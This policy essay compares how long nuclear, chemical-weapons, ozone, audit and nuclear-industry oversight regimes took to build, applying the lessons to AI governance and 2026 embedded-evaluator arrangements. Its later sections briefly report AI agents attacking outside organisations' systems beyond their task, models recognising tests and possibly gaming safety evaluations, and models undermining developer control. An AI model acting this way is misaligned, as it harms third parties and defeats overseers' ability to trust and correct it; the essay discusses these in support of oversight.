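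The agency could fix some weaknesses at once, using powers it already had but rarely used. Fixing others required a new legal text. Officials did the preparatory work from 1991 to 1996 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, 2010). A committee then negotiated the text in about a year, and the agency's board approved it in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. Writing a rule to close the gap therefore took six years, even after a scandal had shown exactly where the gap was. Governments had drafted recommendations for stronger inspection at a conference in 1990, before the discovery, but never formally adopted them. Mayhew (2023) finds that most changes to the inspection system have been reactions to outside events.

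The 1997 powers are also optional. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with full inspection agreements had accepted the protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in November 2022, 52 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, five of its members still had no inspection agreement with the agency, though the treaty requires one.

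Inspectors are not always the first to find a violation. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and reported its findings to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions. An AI agency that could visit only the data centres declared by companies or governments could miss undeclared ones, as the IAEA could miss undeclared nuclear sites before 1991. In a seven-year takeoff, it could not spend six years negotiating a remedy. A treaty that gave the agency broad powers from the start would take longer to agree, but the agency could later use those powers without another treaty.

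### Two slow treaties

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left legal. Talks began in January 1994. India blocked the text in the negotiating conference, where every member had a veto, but the UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty is still not in force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains that it takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 countries on a fixed list, which includes every country with a significant nuclear programme in the mid-1990s. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have only signed it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation has still built most of its monitoring network, with 307 of 337 planned facilities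 certified, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, after more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. But on-site inspections cannot start until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive, and a prompt inspection might have settled the question. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered new American tests, but none had taken place by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

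The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to write but has working inspectors. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, 65 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War, and negotiators finished the text in 1992. The convention took effect in 1997, and inspections began that year. The subject was harder than nuclear testing because civilian factories use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Inspectors therefore needed access to private plants as well as army depots, and companies wanted their trade secrets protected. Members may also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, which can begin within 12 hours of notification. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused government cannot refuse it. The Soviet Union accepted that principle in 1987, 24 years after Khrushchev had refused a single visit. Bennett calls the convention's timing flawless,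 and the final years of negotiation coincided with the end of the Cold War. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. The convention has been less successful against secret stocks, as Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with the inspectors.

The table compares the intervals for all five agreements. The Partial Test Ban's build time ends on the date the treaty entered into force, because it has no inspectors and each side could already watch for violations with its own equipment.

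| Agreement | Waiting time | Negotiating time | Build time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 4 years 8 months, from the 1954 fallout | 4 years 9 months | 11 weeks | Just under 5 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About 9 years, from the scientists' appeals of 1944 | 2 years 10 months | 5 to 6 years | 8 to 9 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 7 years, from the Irish proposal of 1958 | 3 years | About 4 years | About 7 years |
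| Comprehensive Test Ban | 30 years, from the gap left in 1963 | 2 years 8 months | 30 years so far | Unfinished |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 years, from the gas attack of 1915 | 12 years | 5 years | 17 years |

Counting from the start of talks, the Partial Test Ban Treaty took longer to negotiate than three of the other four agreements, although its final round lasted only ten days. It moved faster after the negotiations because it needed no inspectorate and only three governments had to ratify it before it took effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had the shortest negotiation of the five, but its negotiators gave 44 governments a veto by requiring all of them to ratify it before it could enter into force.

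Bennett finds that governments agree on a text more easily if it has no system of verification and if the weapon has no civilian uses. Agreement on AI would therefore be harder, because AI has many civilian uses and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other without verification. He also finds that, apart from nuclear weapons, governments have mostly given up weapons that were losing their military value, whereas AI's military value is not declining.

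### Whether AI is like nuclear technology

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and two colleagues called for an agency like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, and many researchers have made similar proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has had no event like Hiroshima, that software is easy to copy and hard to detect, that private companies build AI, and that AI changes too fast.

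Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since a failed nuclear policy, for example, can be a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make America's lead permanent, and they expect an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage to be rejected too. This is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't show that an AI treaty could follow a nuclear timetable. That depends on the particular objections to the comparison.

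Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The bombing of Hiroshima gave them a common picture of the nuclear danger, but it did not lead to quick agreement. The Baruch Plan failed, and the first IAEA inspection came 17 years after the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study, which Hatz reviews, describes 1944 to 1951 as a time when leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but none of the radical plans survived the Cold War. The crisis over Cuba and the discovery in Iraq killed far fewer people than Hiroshima, and each was followed by an agreement within about six years. Bennett finds that arms control treaties overwhelmingly follow a disaster or an imminent threat, so the critics are right that governments may not act without one. But if a disaster came halfway through a seven-year takeoff, only the Partial Test Ban, which took ten days to negotiate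 in Moscow and eleven weeks to ratify, would fit comfortably into the time left.

The objection about software is more serious. An inspector can weigh uranium, but a developer can copy a trained model onto another computer in minutes without leaving detectable radiation. The usual reply is to control the chips instead. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that the supply of chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each civilian product on the nuclear exporters' joint control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs are also hard to hide because they need huge buildings and as much electricity as a city.

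However, the computing power needed for a given AI result falls quickly, while the amount of uranium in a bomb has not fallen nearly as much. If algorithms kept improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the computing power needed would shrink by a factor of about 1,600 over eight years, roughly the time from Eisenhower's speech to the first inspection. A model that took 100,000 chips to train at the start would take about 60 at the end. Inspectors who counted chips could still limit the most advanced models, which would need the most computing power. But they could not keep an existing dangerous capability out of reach for long, and they could do nothing about a model already stolen or released. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his scheme.

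Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to inspecting AI than governments' limited expertise. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit commercial factories, and a company cannot refuse its own government as Khrushchev refused Kennedy. The US Department of Commerce's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is an example. The governments that met at Geneva in 1958 owned the bombs and employed many of the people who understood them, but much of the expertise on frontier AI is in the companies that inspectors would have to check. Governments would need to hire some of those companies' experts or rely on what the companies tell them.

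Critics' strongest argument is about speed. Reactors were much the same in 1962, when the first inspector arrived, as they had been in 1957, but an AI inspectorate that spent five years writing its methods would be writing them for obsolete models. Belfield notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and expects the path for AI to be similarly long. He thinks small steps would create pressure for further ones, which is plausible over thirty years but would help much less in a seven-year takeoff.

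Preparation could save some of that time. Baker, in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if engineers develop the methods beforehand and the treaty concentrates on chips. The Geneva negotiators of 1958 had similar help, because scientists from both sides had finished a report on how to detect nuclear tests ten weeks before the talks opened. The negotiators still needed four years and nine months to reach a treaty, and it covered only the tests that each side could detect without inspections on the other's territory.

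## The ozone treaties

The usual example of fast global regulation is the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Formal talks lasted only nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). But the protocol came two and a half years after an earlier ozone treaty that contained no cuts, and thirteen years after two chemists first warned about CFCs. Which of these periods is the best guide for AI depends on how much of the earlier work governments would have to repeat.

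### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The ozone layer is a thin band, most of it more than six miles up, that absorbs ultraviolet radiation harmful to living things. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs drift up there intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, as the atmospheric scientist Daniel Albritton explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. When Molina and Rowland made their argument, nobody had yet observed CFCs depleting the ozone layer.

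Some governments acted alone. In 1977 the US Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to wait for proof. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and some Scandinavian countries had similar bans. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), the American market was so large that the US ban alone stopped world emissions from growing for several years. This made a treaty seem less urgent. By the mid-1980s, however, other uses of CFCs had grown enough that world production was rising again by several percent a year.

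In 1981 governments decided to draft a treaty through the United Nations Environment Programme, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes. Countries with spray-can bans wanted others to adopt them, but European governments were protecting a large export industry. The result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed its members to research and monitoring but not to any cuts. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called it "an agreement to disagree".

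The Vienna conference set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. The target came from a separate resolution to reopen talks, which the United States and its allies introduced at the last moment. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) notes that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic.

The new talks opened in December 1986. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls. His team once found an official European instruction typed on a chemical company's letterhead. His opponents in Washington suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. That idea was widely ridiculed, and President Reagan then personally decided in favour of strong controls.

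Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. Rich countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998.

If formal work began in 1981, the waiting time was about seven years, the negotiating time about six, and the build time, up to the first binding limit in July 1989, just under two. That makes the lead time about eight years, similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Counted from the Vienna resolution instead, it was a little over four years.

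### How much the ozone hole mattered

In May 1985, the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. The loss soon became known as the ozone hole, and many accounts treat its discovery as the cause of the Montreal Protocol. A United Nations (2018) handbook also includes it among the discoveries that led to the Vienna Convention, although governments had adopted that convention two months before the paper appeared.

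Albritton, who helped present the science to the negotiators, said soon after the talks that nobody had offered the Antarctic ozone hole as a reason for the Montreal Protocol, because scientists did not yet agree on its cause. Benedick, who took part in the talks, says most of the negotiators considered the hole an anomaly. Militello also judges that it had a negligible effect on the negotiations.

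The negotiators relied on forecasts. Models predicted that if CFC emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to 1% or 2%, but the loss at the latitude of Oslo could still reach 7%, which was an argument for cutting them.

The historians Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, think the negotiators' account leaves out the influence of satellite images. From late 1985, NASA's images of the ozone hole spread through newspapers and television and reached the diplomats. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, also say the hole's political impact helped shape the agreement, along with the interests of the chemical company DuPont and the threat of new American regulation.

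Governments planned a protocol for 1987 before they knew about the ozone hole, so the hole can't explain that plan. It may help explain why the opponents gave way. Negotiators have some reason to understate its influence, since they look better if they acted on foresight than if they reacted to a scare.

The hole had a much clearer effect on the later decision to phase out CFCs. Two weeks after the signing, scientists in Antarctica reported the worst seasonal loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia, and that CFCs were to blame for the hole. Governments had accepted moderate cuts based on a forecast, but they agreed to a complete phase-out only after they had proof.

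The chemistry of ozone loss is discouraging for anyone hoping for a clear warning about AI in time to act. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone before it crossed a threshold and the springtime collapse began.

### Why companies and governments accepted it

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, including DuPont in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that an international limit offered these companies a better market for replacements. Falkner (2005) describes how DuPont and ICI first opposed a binding agreement, later supported one and then raced to sell substitutes. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users announced that it would accept international controls.

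Historians disagree about how close the substitutes were to being ready. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* says that progress on alternatives began long before the protocol and made it easier to agree. But Grevsmühl and Briday write that research made little progress between 1977 and the mid-1980s, and that even the biggest American companies resisted a binding treaty until the last months. Benedick, too, says the protocol's targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987. However, the 50% cut was not due for almost eleven years, which gave chemists time to develop substitutes. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a product derived from citrus fruit.

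Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. The original text, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Restrictions on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow.

The protocol also discouraged exports to non-members. It counted a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 30 to a non-member would therefore have to count all 100 against its own limit. Non-members could expect to lose both customers and suppliers, and a CFC maker would gain little by moving to a non-member country.

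Poor countries needed a different incentive to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay every cut by ten years. In 1990 members added a fund to help pay for the cuts, and agreed that poor countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on whether the money and technology arrived.

The Montreal Protocol's rule for entry into force avoided a mistake later made in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which any one of 44 listed governments can block by not ratifying. The protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers had to join, but it did not require every country on a fixed list to ratify.

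### How members tighten the limits

David Fahey, a scientist who later co-chaired the protocol's assessment panel, compared the 1987 agreement to a brake pedal that would only make the car crash "at a slightly slower speed" (Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) quotes him). Its authors had expected to revise it, and they included a way of doing so, called adjustment, that needs no new round of ratification:

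1. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics, and members use their findings to assess the limits. The first assessment was due in 1990, with others at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change to all members at least six months before they meet.
3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a two-thirds vote is enough. Under the 1987 rule, the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of members' consumption. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this with separate majorities of rich and poor countries.
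4. The UN Secretary-General notifies every member of the decision.
5. Six months later the new limit binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

Members used this procedure in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how much of the main CFCs each schedule let rich countries consume, as a share of the 1986 level.

| Schedule | In force | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
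| Montreal, 1987 | January 1989 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | March 1991 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | September 1993 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The adjustments adopted in London took effect in just over eight months, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same meeting adopted an ordinary amendment, which needed ratifications and took more than two years. The adjustments adopted in Copenhagen took ten months, and the amendment adopted there took nearly nineteen.

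Governments can use adjustments only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The trade rules partly make up for this. Under the current text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019), a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in it.

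Rich countries had to end nearly all production of the main CFCs by 1996, apart from essential uses and some supply to poor countries. The deadline for poor countries was 2010, as the EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* sets out. If a seven-year takeoff had begun when talks opened in December 1986, even this successful treaty would have come late. In December 1993, when the takeoff ended, rich countries could still legally consume as much of the main CFCs as they had in 1986, and a 75% cut was still a few weeks away.

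### What AI has in common with CFCs

AI resembles CFCs most in how few companies supply it. Only a few train the most capable models or make the chips those models need. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it, much as members of the ozone treaty refused to buy CFCs from countries that hadn't joined. The threat would be strong against most countries but weaker against China, which has its own chip industry.

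An AI treaty could also copy the adjustment procedure. Suppose it capped the computing power used in any training run, and members wanted to lower the cap. The London and Copenhagen adjustments took at least fourteen to sixteen months from proposal to effect, including the six months' notice. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could do about three times as much with the same computing power after that long. Members would therefore do better to agree in advance on a cap that fell every year, as the CFC limits did, and use adjustments to correct it.

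The United States would probably resist being outvoted on a technology that matters to its armed forces. One compromise, based on the 1987 voting rule, would be to require that the votes for a new limit also represent at least half of members' AI computing power. If the United States had more than half, no new limit could pass without its consent. Members would also need a way to loosen the cap once they thought it was safe to do so.

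The biggest difference is that AI companies have no substitute to sell. DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers, because people wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. An AI company's customers pay for the capability that a treaty would limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects broad limits to sacrifice large economic benefits. The United States could ban CFCs from spray cans on its own and help the ozone layer without weakening itself, but if it alone stopped developing AI for a year, it would probably lose its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months.

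Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect, because a secret training run releases nothing comparable to CFCs. The 1987 protocol relied on members' own statistics and had no inspectors, but CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them at a few parts per trillion.

Governments also had time to correct a weak first agreement on ozone. Most of the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for around a century, and the models in 1987 predicted losses over 75 years, so negotiators could settle for half the cut they needed and strengthen the agreement three years later. During a takeoff, AI could change more in three years than in the previous ten.

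The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider this design for AI but favour a hybrid, because many framework conventions have proved ineffective. The hybrid would have a wide scope but also set firm obligations from the start on matters where governments already agree.

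If governments opened talks on an AI framework on the first day of a seven-year takeoff and took as long over each stage as they did for ozone, the first limit would take effect about a year after the takeoff ended. Negotiating a treaty with limits from the start could bring that forward to the fifth year, but only if negotiators could move as fast as they did after the Vienna Convention without the four years of argument that came before it.

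## Audits after a disaster: company accounts, nuclear power and AI

A government needs only its own legislature's consent to inspect companies on its territory, whereas the treaties on weapons and ozone needed the consent of rival governments. Legislators can move quickly after a scandal. The United States had a working inspectorate for auditors about two years after the energy company Enron collapsed. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body nine months after their worst accident. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave outside evaluators access about a month after promising it, but no law requires the company to continue.

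### From Enron to the first inspections

Enron hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so it had good reason to keep Enron happy. Andersen staff shredded Enron papers as the investigation of Enron progressed.

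Congress began hearings that month, and the House of Representatives passed a mild bill in April 2002. Reform seemed to be stalling when WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted on 25 June that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses. Three weeks later the Senate passed a stronger bill 97 to 0. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Each year the board inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. A compulsory fee on listed companies pays for most of this, so an audit firm can't cut its inspectors' funding. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Chief executives must certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully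 certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The board's first chairman resigned 18 days after his appointment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, still declared the board ready in April 2003. Inspectors made limited visits to the four largest audit firms that year and began full inspections in 2004. From November 2004, auditors also had to check large companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error, such as requiring a second signature on a payment.

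Small companies were repeatedly given more time to comply. They complained about the cost, with some reason. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found that large companies spent an average of more than $4 million each on the new requirement in its first year. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small companies from the audit of their controls. That was tolerable because fraud at a small company can harm only a limited number of investors. Exempting small AI developers would be safe for a much shorter time. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in two and a half years.

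Sarbanes-Oxley took effect quickly because most of the system already existed. The SEC had been running since 1934, accountants worked to written standards and took professional exams, and listed companies already paid for an audit every year. Congress only had to add a board to inspect the auditors, and the board could hire experienced auditors from the profession. The ideas also predated the crisis. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, had warned in 1998 that auditors were letting clients make their profits look better than they were. In 2000 he tried to stop auditors from consulting for the companies they audited, but the accounting firms and their allies in Congress defeated most of the plan. As with the test ban of 1963, a crisis let governments adopt something they had turned down a few years earlier.

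Hiring inspectors from the profession has a drawback. In 2019 the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists through people it had hired from the board.

### Twenty years to reach China's auditors

The act also covers foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused to let the American inspectors in, citing sovereignty and state secrets. About 200 Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York with audits that no inspector could check.

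In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed in the United States, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if China blocked American inspections of its auditor for three years running. Chinese regulators signed an access agreement in August 2022. American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September, and in December the American audit board announced that it had full access for the first time. The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined.

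Being open to inspection seems to improve audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that foreign audit firms the board could inspect disclosed more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and more often warned that a client might not survive, than foreign firms it could not inspect.

The same law led to inspections in the United States in about a year, but in China only after twenty. The Chinese government gave way when its companies were about to lose American investors. An American inspectorate for AI would need a comparable threat to inspect Chinese developers. A trading ban might put some pressure on Alibaba and Baidu, whose shares trade in the United States, but none on DeepSeek, which is privately held.

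### Nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but that reactor was at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in a memo that it could happen again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

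Utility executives started planning a response in April 1979 and opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO began evaluating plants in 1980, and people who run other plants do much of the inspecting. A team of about 20 spends around two weeks at a plant, watching crews in the control room and following maintenance work. It reports to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their grades compare.

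Plant owners faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under a federal law that Congress amended in 1975, an accident at any American reactor can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage. The maximum is now about $158 million per reactor, or around $15 billion in total. The operators' mutual insurance company also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore threatened every other owner's finances, as well as the public's tolerance of nuclear power. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this mutual dependence in his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

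American plants improved after the accident. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they had fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns, and no American power reactor has melted down since the accident. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and stronger companies bought weak plants in the 1990s.

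The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a better test. INPO criticised its management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and its top executives soon left. INPO was able to push out the chief executive only after the regulator had closed his plant. INPO's visitors and the commission's inspectors also failed for years to notice that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had gone almost all the way through.

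The large audit firms also peer-reviewed one another from the late 1970s, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Deloitte did not have to pay for Andersen's mistakes, and no regulator was prepared to act on a bad review. Peer review worked better in nuclear power, where the reviewers would share the cost of an accident and a government agency could close the plant.

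### Getting evaluators into AI companies

Britain built the first government body for testing advanced AI in about as long as it took the nuclear operators to set up INPO. In April 2023 ministers announced a taskforce with £100 million, and that November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. By May 2024 it had published test results for five models. The United States set up a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither was created with the legal power to demand access to a model, so each depends on what companies agree to share.

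Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do damage during that time. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, which a test of the model won't reveal. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, adds that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of outside organisations unrelated to their task.

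Nobody was hurt in the attack, but it led AI companies to promise more oversight. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for four layers of control: a company's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super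 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that evaluators from METR, the non-profit that measures AI's capabilities, had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of them and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Three weeks later they published their finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

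METR could start so soon because it had done similar work before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, early in 2026, it assessed four companies' internal use of AI agents, with access to their most capable models. Like the audit inspectorate of 2003, the programme used people who already knew the job, though far fewer of them.

OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November, and its terms are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine a single large training run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The research group Transluce will have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal safety tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Transluce's *Announcing an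 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not employee-like access.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI admitted credible assessors without being forced to, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. The programme's best safeguard is the two assessors' willingness to describe their own restrictions. Transluce, for example, will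 report every request for access that OpenAI refuses.

Critics of the Anthropic arrangement mostly object that METR is too close to the company. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. An accountant would usually have to turn down an audit after living with or dating someone at the client. METR also has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding shares in the company or depending on it for money. This rule addresses the kind of financial conflict that consulting created at Andersen, but it doesn't cover friendships.

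Gyges is right about authority, which matters more than the friendships. Nuclear plants have had government inspectors stationed on site since the late 1970s, and federal rules require the operator to give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Amodei and Altman promised the same access, but unlike a nuclear operator, their companies could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that legislation should cover embedded evaluators too.

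The table compares the lead times.

| Inspection system | Formal work began | Adopted | First inspection | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firms in the United States | December 2001 | July 2002 | 2003 | 1 to 2 years |
| Audit firms in China, under the same law | December 2001 | July 2002 | September 2022 | Nearly 21 years |
| INPO | April 1979 | December 1979 | 1980 | 1 to 2 years |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | By May 2024 | About 1 year |
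| METR at Anthropic | September 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | About 1 month |

All the domestic systems could be set up within a five-year takeoff if work on them began early. Waiting for a disaster would use up much of the spare time. Nearly three years passed between Enron's bankruptcy and the first compulsory audits of internal controls. If a comparable AI scandal came at the end of year two, audits of that depth would begin just as the takeoff ended.

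### Tests, auditors and liability

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that will require large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. When Congress tightened audits of American companies in 2002, there was already a profession to carry them out, but AI has no equivalent yet, and one may not develop in the year and a half or so before the Illinois requirement begins.

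An AI audit would first need a standard to audit against. An accountant who suspects a company has booked a sale too early can look up the rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on safety tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to pass them. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it works under. It is useful to know how much access an evaluator had, but that doesn't establish what a safe model looks like.

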